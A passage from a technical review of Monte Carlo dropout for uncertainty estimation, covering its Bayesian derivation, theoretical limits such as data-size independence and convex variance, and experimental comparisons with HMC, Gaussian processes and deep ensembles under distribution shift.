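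These results don't make softmax confidence trustworthy as a probability. Pearce and colleagues say that their results do not address calibration, and they tested unrelated datasets, not damaged versions of familiar images. A network that gave 0.99 confidence to every ordinary image and 0.95 to every unfamiliar one would have a perfect AUROC. The CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues trained in the normal way had a milder form of this problem. Its average confidence was 0.95 on ordinary test images and still 0.80 on house numbers, even though none of its ten answers could be right for a house number. When an ordinary image was paired with a house number, the network gave the ordinary image the higher confidence in 85% of pairs.

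## The mathematics of MC dropout and its limits

Kristiadi and colleagues lowered confidence on inputs far from the training data by averaging predictions over many possible values of the weights. MC dropout also averages over many versions of a network, but it makes them by switching off random units. It can reduce overconfidence under distribution shift only if the predictions of these versions differ more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. The original derivation gives some reason to expect this, but later results show that, in simple networks at least, how much the predictions differ depends heavily on factors unrelated to what the training data cover.

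### Dropout training as approximate Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference uses the training data to update a prior distribution over the weights to a posterior, which favours weights that fit the data. The prediction for a new input is the network's output averaged over the posterior. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a network of useful size, so Gal and Ghahramani used variational inference, which searches a simpler family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior. They showed that ordinary dropout training already carries out such a search.

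1. Define the family. Let M be a layer's weight matrix and r the dropout rate. Each unit feeding into the layer gets a random number z, which is 0 with probability r and 1 otherwise. The layer's random weights are W = M · diag(z), so a zero wipes out everything that unit passes on. One complete set of zeros and ones is a mask.
2. Write down the goal. The usual measure of distance between distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log q(W) − log p(W | data) over weights drawn from the simpler distribution q. Up to a constant, it equals −Σ E_q[log p(yₙ | xₙ, W)] + KL(q ‖ prior), summed over the N training examples. The first term measures how badly the random networks fit the data, and the second how far q strays from the prior.
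3. Estimate the first term by drawing one random mask per example. The result is the loss of a network with random units off, which is the quantity that dropout training lowers.
4. Approximate the second term. The prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance 1/l², where l is a constant called the length-scale. For layers with many units, the KL term is close to ((1 − r)l² / 2) · ‖M‖², plus terms that do not depend on M. A penalty on squared weights is ordinary weight decay.
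5. Divide everything by τN, where τ is the precision of the noise in the data, that is, one over its variance. What remains is the average training loss plus λ‖M‖², with λ = (1 − r)l² / (2τN).

For classification, the loss is cross-entropy and τ is set to 1. Training a network with dropout and weight decay therefore already fits an approximate posterior. Gal and Ghahramani identify the underlying model as a deep Gaussian process, a stack of probability distributions over functions. Their result covers any depth and any activation function, as long as dropout comes before every layer of weights. Many practical networks don't meet this condition because they use dropout only near the output.

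For a numerical prediction, the T passes give outputs ŷ₁ to ŷ_T. The predictive mean is their average, and

variance ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σ ŷ_t² − mean².

Suppose r = 0.2, l = 1, N = 1,000 and λ = 0.0001. Then τ = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and the noise variance 1/τ is 0.25. If four passes give 2.1, 2.5, 1.9 and 2.3, their mean is 2.2 and their variance is 0.05, so the predictive variance is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. The noise variance is the same for every input, so only the variance between passes can change when an input is unusual.

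### What Gal and Ghahramani claimed for it

The paper's main claim is that existing networks already contain information about their own uncertainty, which can be extracted without reducing accuracy or increasing computational complexity. On ten regression benchmarks, MC dropout gave the correct values a higher average log-probability than two specialised Bayesian methods did. On Boston house prices, even a very low dropout rate improved the average log-probability from −2.59 to −2.46. The test examples came from random splits of the same datasets, so these results do not measure performance under distribution shift.

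Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii, then had them predict values far beyond the last date. With dropout switched off, a network confidently predicted a value that made no sense. With MC dropout, the prediction was just as wrong, but the spread across forward passes was wide. The spread kept growing with distance from the data for ReLU networks but stayed bounded for networks with tanh units, whose outputs level off.

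In the second demonstration, they rotated an image of the digit 1 in twelve steps and ran 100 passes on each. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. Near the change from 1 to 5, the winning class could have a high average softmax output even when individual passes were spread over almost the whole range from 0 to 1. They argued that a person should label such an image. The passes can therefore disagree on an unusual input, but a single rotated digit isn't enough to test whether the averaged probabilities match the accuracy.

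### Why averaging lowers confidence

Write p_k(t) for the probability of class k on pass t. Then

max_k [(1/T) Σ_t p_k(t)] ≤ (1/T) Σ_t [max_k p_k(t)].

The left side is the confidence of the averaged prediction, and the right side is the average confidence of the single passes. On each pass, the probability of any class is at most the confidence of that pass, so its average over all passes is at most the average confidence. The two sides are equal only when the same class has the highest probability, or ties for it, on every pass.

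Suppose three passes give forest probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, with water as the only alternative. Their confidences are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which average 0.8, but the averaged prediction is forest at 0.667. If the third pass had given forest 0.7, its confidence would have been the same, but the averaged prediction would have been forest at 0.8. Averaging the predictions lowers confidence below the passes' average confidence only when they disagree about the answer, so it has no such effect when every pass makes the same mistake.

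The inequality compares the confidence of MC dropout with that of its own passes, not with that of the usual single pass, which keeps every unit on. With two classes, averaging can't raise confidence above that of the usual pass if the logit difference varies symmetrically around its value in that pass. In a deep network, switching units off may also shift the centre of the logit difference's distribution, and then averaging could raise confidence above that of the usual pass.

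MC dropout can lower confidence without making it calibrated. Suppose a two-class classifier has a confidence of 0.99 on every pass over some foggy images, and nine passes in ten choose the same class for each image. The averaged confidence is then 0.892. If the classifier gets only 60% of these images right, MC dropout has reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy by about a quarter, from 0.39 to 0.29. Disagreement between passes also lowers confidence on clear images, which may make a well-calibrated classifier underconfident.

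### Confidence far from the data

Combining the inequality's setting with Hein's theorem on ReLU networks gives a prediction about distant inputs. Switching units off leaves a smaller ReLU network, so the theorem applies to each thinned network separately, provided it meets the theorem's conditions. Far enough along a ray, each mask therefore gives nearly all its probability to one class. Averaging numbers that are close to 0 or 1 amounts to counting votes:

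averaged probability of class k → share of masks whose network chooses k.

There are finitely many masks, so the limit of the average is the average of the limits. Far from the training data, MC dropout's confidence therefore tends to the largest share of masks that predict the same class. This limit is 1 if all the masks agree, as for a single network, and 0.5 if they split evenly between two classes. With T = 10 sampled masks, it is always a multiple of 0.1.

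A network with three hidden units makes this concrete. For a positive input x, let the difference between its two logits be 2x + 2x − x, with one term from each unit. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the second class wins only if the third unit alone stays on, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. All three units are off with probability 0.008, which gives a tie. Confidence in the first class therefore tends to 0.960 + 0.004 = 0.964. At a rate of 0.5 it tends to 0.813. If the third term is +x instead, the units all pull the same way, and the limit at a rate of 0.2 rises to 0.996. (The tie breaks one of Hein's conditions, but in a layer of hundreds of units the chance of switching everything off is negligible.)

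The cap resembles the one Kristiadi and colleagues derived for Gaussian weights, which is also a share of weight values favouring one class. But the argument doesn't show that the masks will disagree about inputs far from the data. Dropout training may even encourage agreement, since it penalises a network whose answer on a training example changes when a few units are missing.

In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved that, under mild conditions on the network, a ReLU classifier's uncertainty scores converge to fixed values as a single input feature, such as one measurement in a patient's record, grows without bound. The result covers the maximum softmax probability, the entropy, the variance between passes and the mutual information, and it applies to single networks, MC dropout and ensembles. The thesis *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) restates the theorem.

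People use mutual information to isolate epistemic uncertainty. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual passes. Far from the training data, each pass is nearly certain, so the second term is close to zero and what remains is the entropy of how the passes split between the classes. With two classes, an 80–20 split gives 0.50 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69, and full agreement gives zero.

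Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these methods cannot reliably detect OOD inputs. Their theorem rules out uncertainty that keeps growing with distance, but the uncertainty could still level off at a high value. For example, a vote share that settled at 0.55 would still flag a distant input. In the vote-share argument, this level depends on how much the masks agree, which neither that argument nor the theorem determines.

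The growing spread in the carbon dioxide experiment is consistent with this. A regression network has no softmax at the end, so each thinned ReLU network extrapolates along its own straight line, and the lines move apart. In a classifier the logits also move apart, but softmax turns each thinned network's logits into a near-certain prediction.

### A model in which the amount of data does not matter

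Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (Verdoja and Kyrki, 2021) tests this in a network simple enough to solve by hand, correcting an earlier calculation by Ian Osband. The network has no input and only has to estimate the mean ȳ of a set of numbers. It has K units, each on with probability 1 − r, and outputs the sum of the weights of the units that are on.

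Training with dropout tends to make all the weights equal to some value w. The number of active units then follows a binomial distribution, so

mean output = wK(1 − r), variance = w²Kr(1 − r).

The expected squared distance from ȳ is the variance plus the squared error of the mean output. Setting its derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = ȳ / (K(1 − r) + r), and so variance = Kr(1 − r)ȳ² / (K(1 − r) + r)².

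With 500 units, a target mean of 10 and a dropout rate of 0.2, the weight is 10 / 400.2 = 0.025 and the variance is 0.050. At a rate of 0.5, the weight is 0.040 and the variance is 0.199. The formula doesn't include the number of training examples or their noise.

For comparison, if a Bayesian knows the noise level and has no strong prior opinion, the posterior variance of the mean after n examples is the noise variance divided by n.

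| Training data | Bayesian variance | MC dropout, rate 0.2 | MC dropout, rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 examples, noise s.d. 1 | 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.199 |
| 3,200 examples, noise s.d. 1 | 0.0003 | 0.050 | 0.199 |
| 3,200 examples, noise s.d. 10 | 0.031 | 0.050 | 0.199 |

At a dropout rate of 0.2, MC dropout underestimates the variance after 10 examples and overestimates it by a factor of about 160 after 3,200 examples with the same noise. The rate that would give the right variance is different in each row.

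Verdoja and Kyrki trained the network on the two larger datasets. With a dropout rate of 0.2, the measured variances were 0.058 for the less noisy data and 0.076 for the noisier data. With a rate of 0.5, they were 0.214 and 0.249. Verdoja and Kyrki attribute the differences from theory to sampling noise, which seems unlikely for estimates from a million passes. A more plausible cause is that training left the weights slightly unequal, which always increases the variance. Whatever the cause, multiplying the noise in the data by ten raised the variance by less than a third, while raising the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 more than tripled it.

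The formula also makes the variance proportional to ȳ², so the variance depends on where the measurement scale places zero. If a network with a dropout rate of 0.2 estimates a temperature of 10 °C, the standard deviation is 0.22 °C. In kelvin, the same temperature is 283 K and the standard deviation is 6.3 K, although the data contain the same information.

Verdoja and Kyrki found similar behaviour in a small non-linear network trained on 32,000 examples. On noisy data with a constant mean, the spread of the predictions depended on the dropout rate. On curves without noise, the spread was widest where the curve was highest. These networks had no bias term in the last layer. With a bias, the network trained on the constant function set its weights to zero and used the bias to output the constant, so the variance disappeared. Verdoja and Kyrki suggest using dropout only in the inner layers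 when the outputs vary widely, because later non-linear layers can weaken the link between the size of the output and the spread.

The dropout rate matters less in some networks. In the carbon dioxide experiment, Gal and Ghahramani found that tanh networks with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 started with different amounts of uncertainty but were almost indistinguishable after full training. A deep network has more ways to adapt its weights to the rate than a single layer does. However, the experiment used only one small dataset and two similar rates.

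### Duplicating the dataset

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves a more general lemma, which applies to any architecture, loss and regulariser. If the dropout rate is fixed, duplicating the whole dataset does not change the MC dropout distribution. Training minimises the average loss over the examples plus a penalty, and copying every example does not change the average, so the same weights remain optimal. A Bayesian posterior would narrow, because the copies would count as new evidence.

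Osband and colleagues call the lemma somewhat contrived, since real datasets do not grow by copying. It is still relevant in practice because fresh data of the same kind change the average loss very little once there are many examples. In a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, they found that the dropout spread did not settle as they added data, while the spread of networks trained on resampled data was much more sensible.

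A persistent spread also affects decisions. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, one that pays out 50% of the time and one that pays out 51%. Before each pull, it runs one random dropout pass and picks the machine with the higher estimate. In a single-layer network with 500 units and a dropout rate of 0.2, the standard deviation of each estimate is about 2.2% of its mean, or 0.011. The agent then picks the worse machine about 27% of the time, however long it has been playing. Osband and colleagues proved in general that the total loss in such problems grows in proportion to the number of pulls.

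A reasonable objection to the lemma is that weight decay should depend on the size of the dataset. In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, the weight decay λ equals (1 − r)l² / (2τN), where N is the number of data points, so doubling the data while keeping λ fixed also changes the prior or the assumed noise. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) also points out that, with a fixed prior, weight decay has to fall as the dataset grows. If λ is halved when the data double, the trained weights change and the lemma no longer applies.

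This does not solve the problem in the single-layer case, where the standard deviation divided by the mean is √(r / (K(1 − r))). This ratio does not depend on λ or N, so reducing the weight decay increases the mean and the spread by the same factor. The spread can vanish only if the estimate goes to zero, the number of units grows, or the dropout rate falls.

### Learning the dropout rate

In their original experiments, Gal and Ghahramani chose the dropout rate for each task. People often tune it by training several networks and keeping the one that gives held-out data the highest probability. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) explain that the rate matters because a network with a fixed rate can lower its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, but it needs those weights to fit the data. They call this a degeneracy of the model and learn the rate during training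 instead.

Doing so requires a term that earlier derivations could ignore. For a layer with K input units, the KL penalty is, up to a constant,

(l²(1 − r) / 2) · ‖M‖² − K · H(r), where H(r) = −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

H is the entropy of a single on/off choice and is highest at r = 0.5, so the entropy term pulls the rate towards 0.5, while fitting the data pulls it towards zero. Because the objective divides the whole penalty by N, the pull towards 0.5 weakens as data accumulate. For a layer with 1,024 units, the entropy term favours a rate of 0.5 over 0.2 by about 20 per example when there are 10 examples, and by 0.02 when there are 10,000. Copying the dataset now changes the result, so Osband's lemma does not apply.

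Training by gradient descent also needs a smooth substitute for the random zeros and ones. Gal and colleagues draw a uniform random number u between 0 and 1 and compute

z̃ = σ( [ln r − ln(1 − r) + ln u − ln(1 − u)] / t ),

where z̃ near 1 means that the unit is off. With r = 0.2 and a small smoothing constant t = 0.1, u = 0.9 gives z̃ = 0.9997 and u = 0.5 gives about 0.000001. The switch happens at u = 0.8, so the unit is off about 20% of the time, and a small change in r now produces a small, computable change in the loss.

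When the network was trained on 10 noisy points from a straight line, the learned dropout rates were close to 0.5 in every layer. With 10,000 points, they were between 0.2 and 0.4, and epistemic uncertainty was lower. In a network that labels every pixel of a road scene, learning the rates gave a 67.4% overlap between predicted and true regions, compared with 67.2% for a hand-tuned rate, and improved calibration.

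Results on regression benchmarks were less clear. Across nine datasets, the learned dropout rate ranked worse on average than the hand-tuned one in the log-probability of the correct values (3.56 against 2.56 among four methods, where 1 is best). Its average rank became about the same as the hand-tuned rate's, at 2.44, only after a further step that refitted the noise level. Osband and colleagues add that learning the rate improves the approximation in the limit of large data, but with no guarantee of how quickly it improves or how far it remains from exact inference.

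A more basic limitation under distribution shift is that each layer has a single learned rate, which is shared by every input and reflects the total amount of data. Learning the rate can make the overall spread more sensible, but how the spread varies between inputs still depends on the weights. The straight-line experiment measured uncertainty on new points from the same distribution as the training data, so it could not show whether the spread was wider elsewhere. A rate tuned on held-out data has the same weakness as a temperature fitted that way, because the held-out examples contain no evidence about the shift.

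### No extra uncertainty between clusters

Foong and colleagues proved that, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and dropout on the hidden units but not the inputs, the variance of the output is a convex function of the input. The variance at any point on the line segment between two inputs therefore cannot exceed the larger of the variances at the two ends.

The proof is short. The first layer has no randomness, so hidden unit i has a fixed value max(0, a_i(x)), where a_i is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The output adds up these values with weights w_i, and dropout switches each one off independently. The variance of the sum is therefore the sum of the variances:

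variance(x) = Σ r(1 − r) · w_i² · max(0, a_i(x))².

Each term is convex because it is zero on one side of a boundary and a rising parabola on the other, and a sum of convex functions is convex.

Suppose a sensor network has training data at −1 and +1 and none in between. With the two hidden units max(0, x) and max(0, −x), output weights of 1 and a dropout rate of 0.5, the variance is 0.25x². It is 0.25 at both clusters and zero at x = 0, where there is no training data. Other weights can flatten the curve or move its lowest point, but none can make the variance between the clusters exceed the variance at both clusters. Since the theorem holds for all weights and dropout rates, more training, different weight decay or a learned dropout rate cannot help.

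For a classifier, the theorem describes the logits. If the two clusters belong to different classes, the logits must cross between them, and confidence will be low near the crossing anyway. If the clusters belong to the same class, the classifier may assign high confidence to inputs in the gap, with predictions that vary little between passes.

A convex variance would not be a fault if exact Bayesian inference also produced one, as it does for linear regression. Foong and colleagues tested this by comparing networks of 50 hidden units on two clusters of points in a plane. Their references were Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way to sample from the posterior, and the Gaussian process that a Bayesian network approaches as it becomes infinitely wide. The two references agreed almost perfectly, and both were clearly less certain between the clusters than near them. MC dropout was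 equally confident in both places, so the fault lies in the approximation rather than the Bayesian model.

Deeper networks can in principle avoid this limit. Foong and colleagues proved that some network with two hidden layers and no dropout on the inputs can approximate both any continuous mean and any continuous, non-negative variance as closely as desired. The construction uses some units in the second hidden layer to control the mean and others to control the variance. In a simplified example with dropout, two units both have the value s(x), and their output weights are c and −c. Their average contributions cancel, but their variances add up to 2r(1 − r)c²s(x)². If the first layer has computed a function s(x) with a hump between the clusters, the variance also has a hump there.

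The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Foong and colleagues trained networks of increasing depth and compared their standard deviation with that of the matching Gaussian process at 300 points along the line through both clusters. MC dropout's standard deviation was often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at them, and adding layers did not fix this. In another test, they started from weights that already gave the right hump in standard deviation between the clusters, but the hump disappeared when they continued with normal training. This suggests that the training objective is at least part of the problem.

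They also looked for practical consequences in a dataset of 11,934 ship engine records, each with 14 measurements. Each model started with five labelled records. They then added 50 more, one at a time, always choosing the record for which the model's prediction was most uncertain. The table shows the test error afterwards, alongside the error after adding 50 records at random.

| Hidden layers | MC dropout, chosen by uncertainty | MC dropout, random | Gaussian process, chosen by uncertainty | Gaussian process, random |
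|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Good uncertainty estimates cut the Gaussian process's error to about a third. MC dropout's estimates tripled the shallow network's error and made little difference to the deeper ones. The shallow network kept selecting records from clusters it had already sampled heavily because its uncertainty there did not fall, the failure Osband's lemma describes. Foong and colleagues chose this dataset because such methods had failed on it before, so the result shows how bad the problem can get but not how common it is. The theorem is also most relevant to inputs with few dimensions, because a new image with thousands of pixels rarely lies on a line between two training images.

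### Whether MC dropout is Bayesian

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) that the method is essentially non-Bayesian. With P weights that can each be on or off, its approximate posterior puts all its probability on at most 2^P points. If a model has two weights with fitted values 3 and 2, the points are (3, 2), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0), and each has probability 1/4 at a dropout rate of 0.5. MC dropout therefore sets the first weight to zero half the time, however precisely the data determine it.

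Le Folgoc and colleagues illustrate this with a curve built from ten bumps of adjustable height. They knew the true heights and could calculate the exact posterior, which has a single peak. MC dropout approximated this posterior with 1,024 separate curves, none of them the true one. The true model therefore had probability zero, and the KL divergence from the exact posterior to the approximation was infinite. Simple Gaussian approximations gave finite divergences, mostly between 1 and 4. The many peaks, which people sometimes count as a strength of the method, came from the dropout masks and contained no information about the data.

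The zero probability is the weaker part of this criticism. Any finite collection of networks, including a deep ensemble, almost surely misses the exact true weights, yet its averaged predictions may still be good. Gal and Ghahramani's derivation surrounds each point with a very narrow Gaussian, and they note that the KL divergence goes to infinity as the Gaussian's width goes to zero. They avoid this by fixing the width at a value such as 10⁻³³, so that it contributes only a constant. The derivation of the training objective still holds, but the claim that the approximation is close to the posterior becomes harder to interpret.

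The placement of the points is a more serious problem. When training moves the fitted weights, all the other points move with them, since each is a copy of the fitted weights with some entries set to zero. Le Folgoc and colleagues therefore propose a different interpretation, in which MC dropout changes the model by adding a prior belief that many weights are zero, then samples the on/off variables from that prior without updating them on the data. This would explain why a fixed dropout rate produces a spread that doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

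Defenders of the method can accept all of this, because a score may be useful without being a true posterior. *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) takes roughly this position. It states that the dropout distribution is not the exact Bayesian one and can be miscalibrated, but still treats the method as a lightweight, practical way to estimate epistemic uncertainty. A review on the Alignment Forum, *neural uncertainty estimation for alignment*, calls sampling with dropout "theoretically silly" but grants that it works well enough in experiments for people to keep using it.

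The same review offers an explanation that doesn't rely on a posterior. Dropout adds noise inside the network, and an answer that changes easily under noise deserves less trust. Networks trained on data with some noisy examples may also learn to predict the overall class frequencies when their internal signals become unclear, and dropout may add enough noise to trigger this. If so, dropout lowers confidence somewhat on every input, and it helps under shift only if unfamiliar inputs are more sensitive to the noise than familiar ones.

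## Small experiments that compare MC dropout with fuller Bayesian inference

In a small test problem, researchers choose the function and the noise, so they know the right answer everywhere, even where the network has seen no data. They can also compute a near-exact Bayesian answer. This lets them check directly whether a model's uncertainty band covers the true function and whether it widens where the Bayesian band does. With a photo dataset they have only the labels, which show how often a model is right but not how uncertain it should have been about any one picture.

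### A curve with a gap in the data

In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2026), three methods learn a curve of the form

f(x) = sin(4x) + r₀ + r₁x + (r₂ + ½)x²,

where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are random numbers from a standard Gaussian. The training points lay between −1 and −0.5 and between 0.5 and 1, which left a gap in the middle and unseen stretches beyond both ends. There were 15, 50 or 150 of them, with noise of standard deviation 0.05. A further test with 50 points raised the noise to 0.2.

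The MC dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15. One reference was a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Its posterior has an exact formula in problems like this. The other reference was a Bayesian neural network, whose weights the researchers sampled with a variant of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC).

Both reference methods had narrow bands near the training points and wide ones in the gap and beyond the ends. MC dropout's band had nearly the same width everywhere, and it was sometimes narrower away from the data than near it. More training points brought all three methods closer to the true curve but did not change this pattern. Extra noise widened MC dropout's band by a similar amount in every region. Verdoja and Kyrki had already found that the spread of MC dropout's predictions need not depend on the amount of data.

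Djupskås and colleagues then retrained the dropout network from different random seeds. The predicted curves varied considerably, with a mean squared error between 0.14 and 0.33 in four runs, but the band was flat in each run. When they merged the predictions from several seeds, the band took on roughly the Bayesian shape. The merged variance is the average variance within the models plus the variance between their means. Suppose each model has a standard deviation of 0.10 at every input, while the means differ with a standard deviation of 0.03 near the data and 0.40 in the gap. The merged standard deviation is then 0.10 near the data and 0.41 in the gap, and all of the increase comes from retraining. In the experiment, the merged band came even closer to the Bayesian shape when the networks were trained without dropout, which makes the method much like a deep ensemble. This requires training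 several networks and running forward passes through all of them.

A second test used a function of two inputs that rippled rapidly inside a circle, with training points only outside it. The Gaussian process had 500 training points and the dropout network had 10,000, which gave them similar fits to the training data. Inside the circle, the Gaussian process's variance rose, while MC dropout's variance stayed level even though its errors were large.

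Djupskås and colleagues say that more experiments are needed before anyone rejects MC dropout. Their networks were small, and they tuned the settings only once. They also applied dropout only to the hidden layers, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's derivation requires it before every layer of weights. The two reference models were imperfect too. The Bayesian network used tanh units instead of ReLU, so it was not the exact posterior of the dropout network, and the Gaussian process's covariance function widens its uncertainty band away from the data whatever the true function is. But the large errors inside the circle are measured against the true surface, so they don't depend on either reference.

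The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) shows the same failure in an example where, far from the data, the prediction departs from the true function but the dropout band stays narrow. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on a problem where the true function was a known formula for turbulent stresses. MC dropout gave less accurate predictions than a Gaussian process, a deep ensemble and variational inference. However, the reported dropout rate was 0.1%, in a network with 40 hidden units. If that figure is right, about 96% of the passes had every unit on, so the comparison is weak evidence about MC dropout at the rates people normally use.

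### Why the carbon dioxide example looked better

In Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide experiment, the dropout spread did grow beyond the last measurement. The dropout rate alone can't explain the difference from Djupskås's result, because they used rates of 0.1 and 0.2, and Djupskås used 0.15. Their networks were also far larger, with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units, and networks with fewer layers failed to fit the data.

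Distance probably matters too. The straight lines that thinned ReLU networks follow beyond the data need room to separate. Suppose they differ with a standard deviation of 0.10 at the edge of the data, and their slopes differ independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. At a distance d from the edge, the spread is

√(0.10² + (0.2d)²),

which is 0.12 at d = 0.3 and 1.0 at d = 5. The curve experiment went only about 0.3 beyond its training points, so a band that looked flat there might have widened farther out. Gal and Ghahramani judged their example at a point far from the data.

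This can't account for the flat band in the gap, where the network has data on both sides. In an appendix, Gal and Ghahramani also tested gaps by removing stretches from a record of the sun's brightness. The band of a five-layer dropout network widened over the missing stretches but was still too narrow, while the Gaussian process's band was too wide. This doesn't contradict Foong's convexity theorem, which rules out extra variance in a gap only for networks with one hidden layer. Depth and width may explain why this network did better than Djupskås's, but nobody varied them in one experiment on the same data, and Foong's deeper networks were still overconfident between clusters.

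The two papers also set different standards. The carbon dioxide plot shows that the uncertainty band widens, but not that it is wide enough. In the same appendix, Gal and Ghahramani state that the dropout model is not calibrated, because the scale of its uncertainty depends on the data and on the choice of network. They suggest comparing the spread on a new input with the spreads on the training inputs. A standard deviation of 5 is a warning if nearly all the others lie between 0.2 and 2, but not if most lie between 10 and 15. This comparison corrects for a band of the wrong overall width, but it doesn't help if the band is flat, because an input in the gap would then have about the same spread as the training inputs.

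### When a better posterior gives worse predictions

If MC dropout fails because it approximates the posterior badly, a more faithful method should do better under shift. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* by running HMC for a 20-layer image network on 512 specialised processors. For CIFAR-10, the computation equalled more than 60 million ordinary passes through the training set.

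The table compares HMC with methods that need less computation, on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same images with added noise, blur and other damage. Langevin sampling adds noise to training and keeps many successive states of the network. Mean-field variational inference gives each weight its own independent Gaussian. The distance column shows how much predicted probability, on average, would have to move between classes to match HMC's predictions on ordinary images.

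| Method | Distance from HMC | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.074 (between its own runs) | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Langevin sampling | 0.110 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 0.115 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.136 | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Single trained network | 0.190 | 83.4% | 71.0% |

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) was the most accurate method on ordinary images, but it and the single network were the least accurate on damaged ones. On the most heavily pixelated images, HMC's accuracy was 44% and the single network's was 69%. The comparison did not include MC dropout.

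*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains the result. The simplest case is a set of handwritten digits whose corner pixels are always zero (black).

1. The network multiplies a weight attached to such a pixel by zero in every training example, so the weight has no effect on how well the network fits the data.
2. The data therefore contain no information about the weight, and its posterior is the same as its prior.
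3. Ordinary training with weight decay looks for the single most probable value, which is zero under the usual Gaussian prior.
4. If noise later brightens the pixel, the ordinary network still disregards it, but each network sampled from the posterior multiplies it by a random number.

Suppose 100 pixels that were always black now have the value 1, and each weight has a prior variance of 0.01, the value used for Gaussian priors in the digit experiments. Every unit in the first hidden layer of a sampled network receives an extra random input with variance 100 × 0.01 = 1, while the same unit in the ordinary network receives no extra input.

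The same happens whenever some weighted sum of the pixels is constant across the training images, as when two neighbouring pixels always have equal brightness. The training images then don't constrain the weights along that direction. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter all over an image, have this problem when such a relation holds in every small patch. Izmailov and colleagues tested the explanation by adding noise to digits along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. HMC's accuracy fell sharply, while the ordinary network's hardly changed. When the noise was added along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust.

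On clean digits, a normally trained fully connected network, mean-field variational inference and HMC all scored about 98%. With random noise added to every pixel, the normally trained network scored 70.6%, mean-field variational inference 62.5% and HMC 43.2%. A shortage of training data has a similar effect, because the data cover fewer directions. With 50 training digits, HMC scored 53.4% and the normally trained network 66.4%, but with 1,000 the two were level.

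In linear regression with a zero-mean prior, the random contributions average out, so a brightened pixel widens the uncertainty band without changing the average prediction. This is how an uncertainty estimate should respond. A network with hidden layers is not linear in its weights, so the random contributions can also change the average prediction and make it wrong.

HMC's lower accuracy often came with poor calibration. On damaged images, its ECE was better on average than a single network's, but under heavy damage it was much worse than a deep ensemble's. For pixelation and one kind of noise at the highest severity, HMC's ECE was worse than even the single network's. HMC was still slightly better than the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of 0.881 against 0.853 for house numbers. So the posterior contained useful information about unfamiliarity, even though its averaged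 probabilities were unreliable on damaged images.

### What this means for MC dropout

MC dropout largely escapes the problem because it is only loosely Bayesian. Its weights come from ordinary training with weight decay, which pushes the weights on uninformative directions towards zero, and switching units off does not make those weights larger. Izmailov and colleagues use this argument to explain why its predictions degrade less under noise than HMC's. However, if the weights on a direction are zero under every mask, a change along that direction cannot make the passes disagree. The network stays accurate when the change is irrelevant, such as specks in the corner of a digit image, but disagreement between passes cannot reveal a change that matters.

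The remedy in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* is a different prior for the first layer. Instead of the same variance in every direction, the weights get the covariance

αΣ + εI,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. In a direction where the training images never vary, Σ contributes nothing and the variance is only ε. With ε = 0.0001, the 100 brightened pixels would add a variance of 0.01 instead of 1.

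This prior made HMC competitive with deep ensembles in most of the CIFAR-10 tests, in both accuracy and ECE. For a convolutional digit network under random noise, it raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3%. It did little against fog or added brightness, which shift all the pixels in the same direction. A second prior, which keeps the sum of each filter's weights near zero, worked better there, but neither prior fixed every kind of damage. In *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, Wang and Aitchison (2022) instead reused existing HMC samples and adjusted the relations between neighbouring pixels in the damaged images to match those in the training images. This clearly beat ordinary deep ensembles on CIFAR-10-C, but unlike the other methods, it needs a batch of the damaged images.

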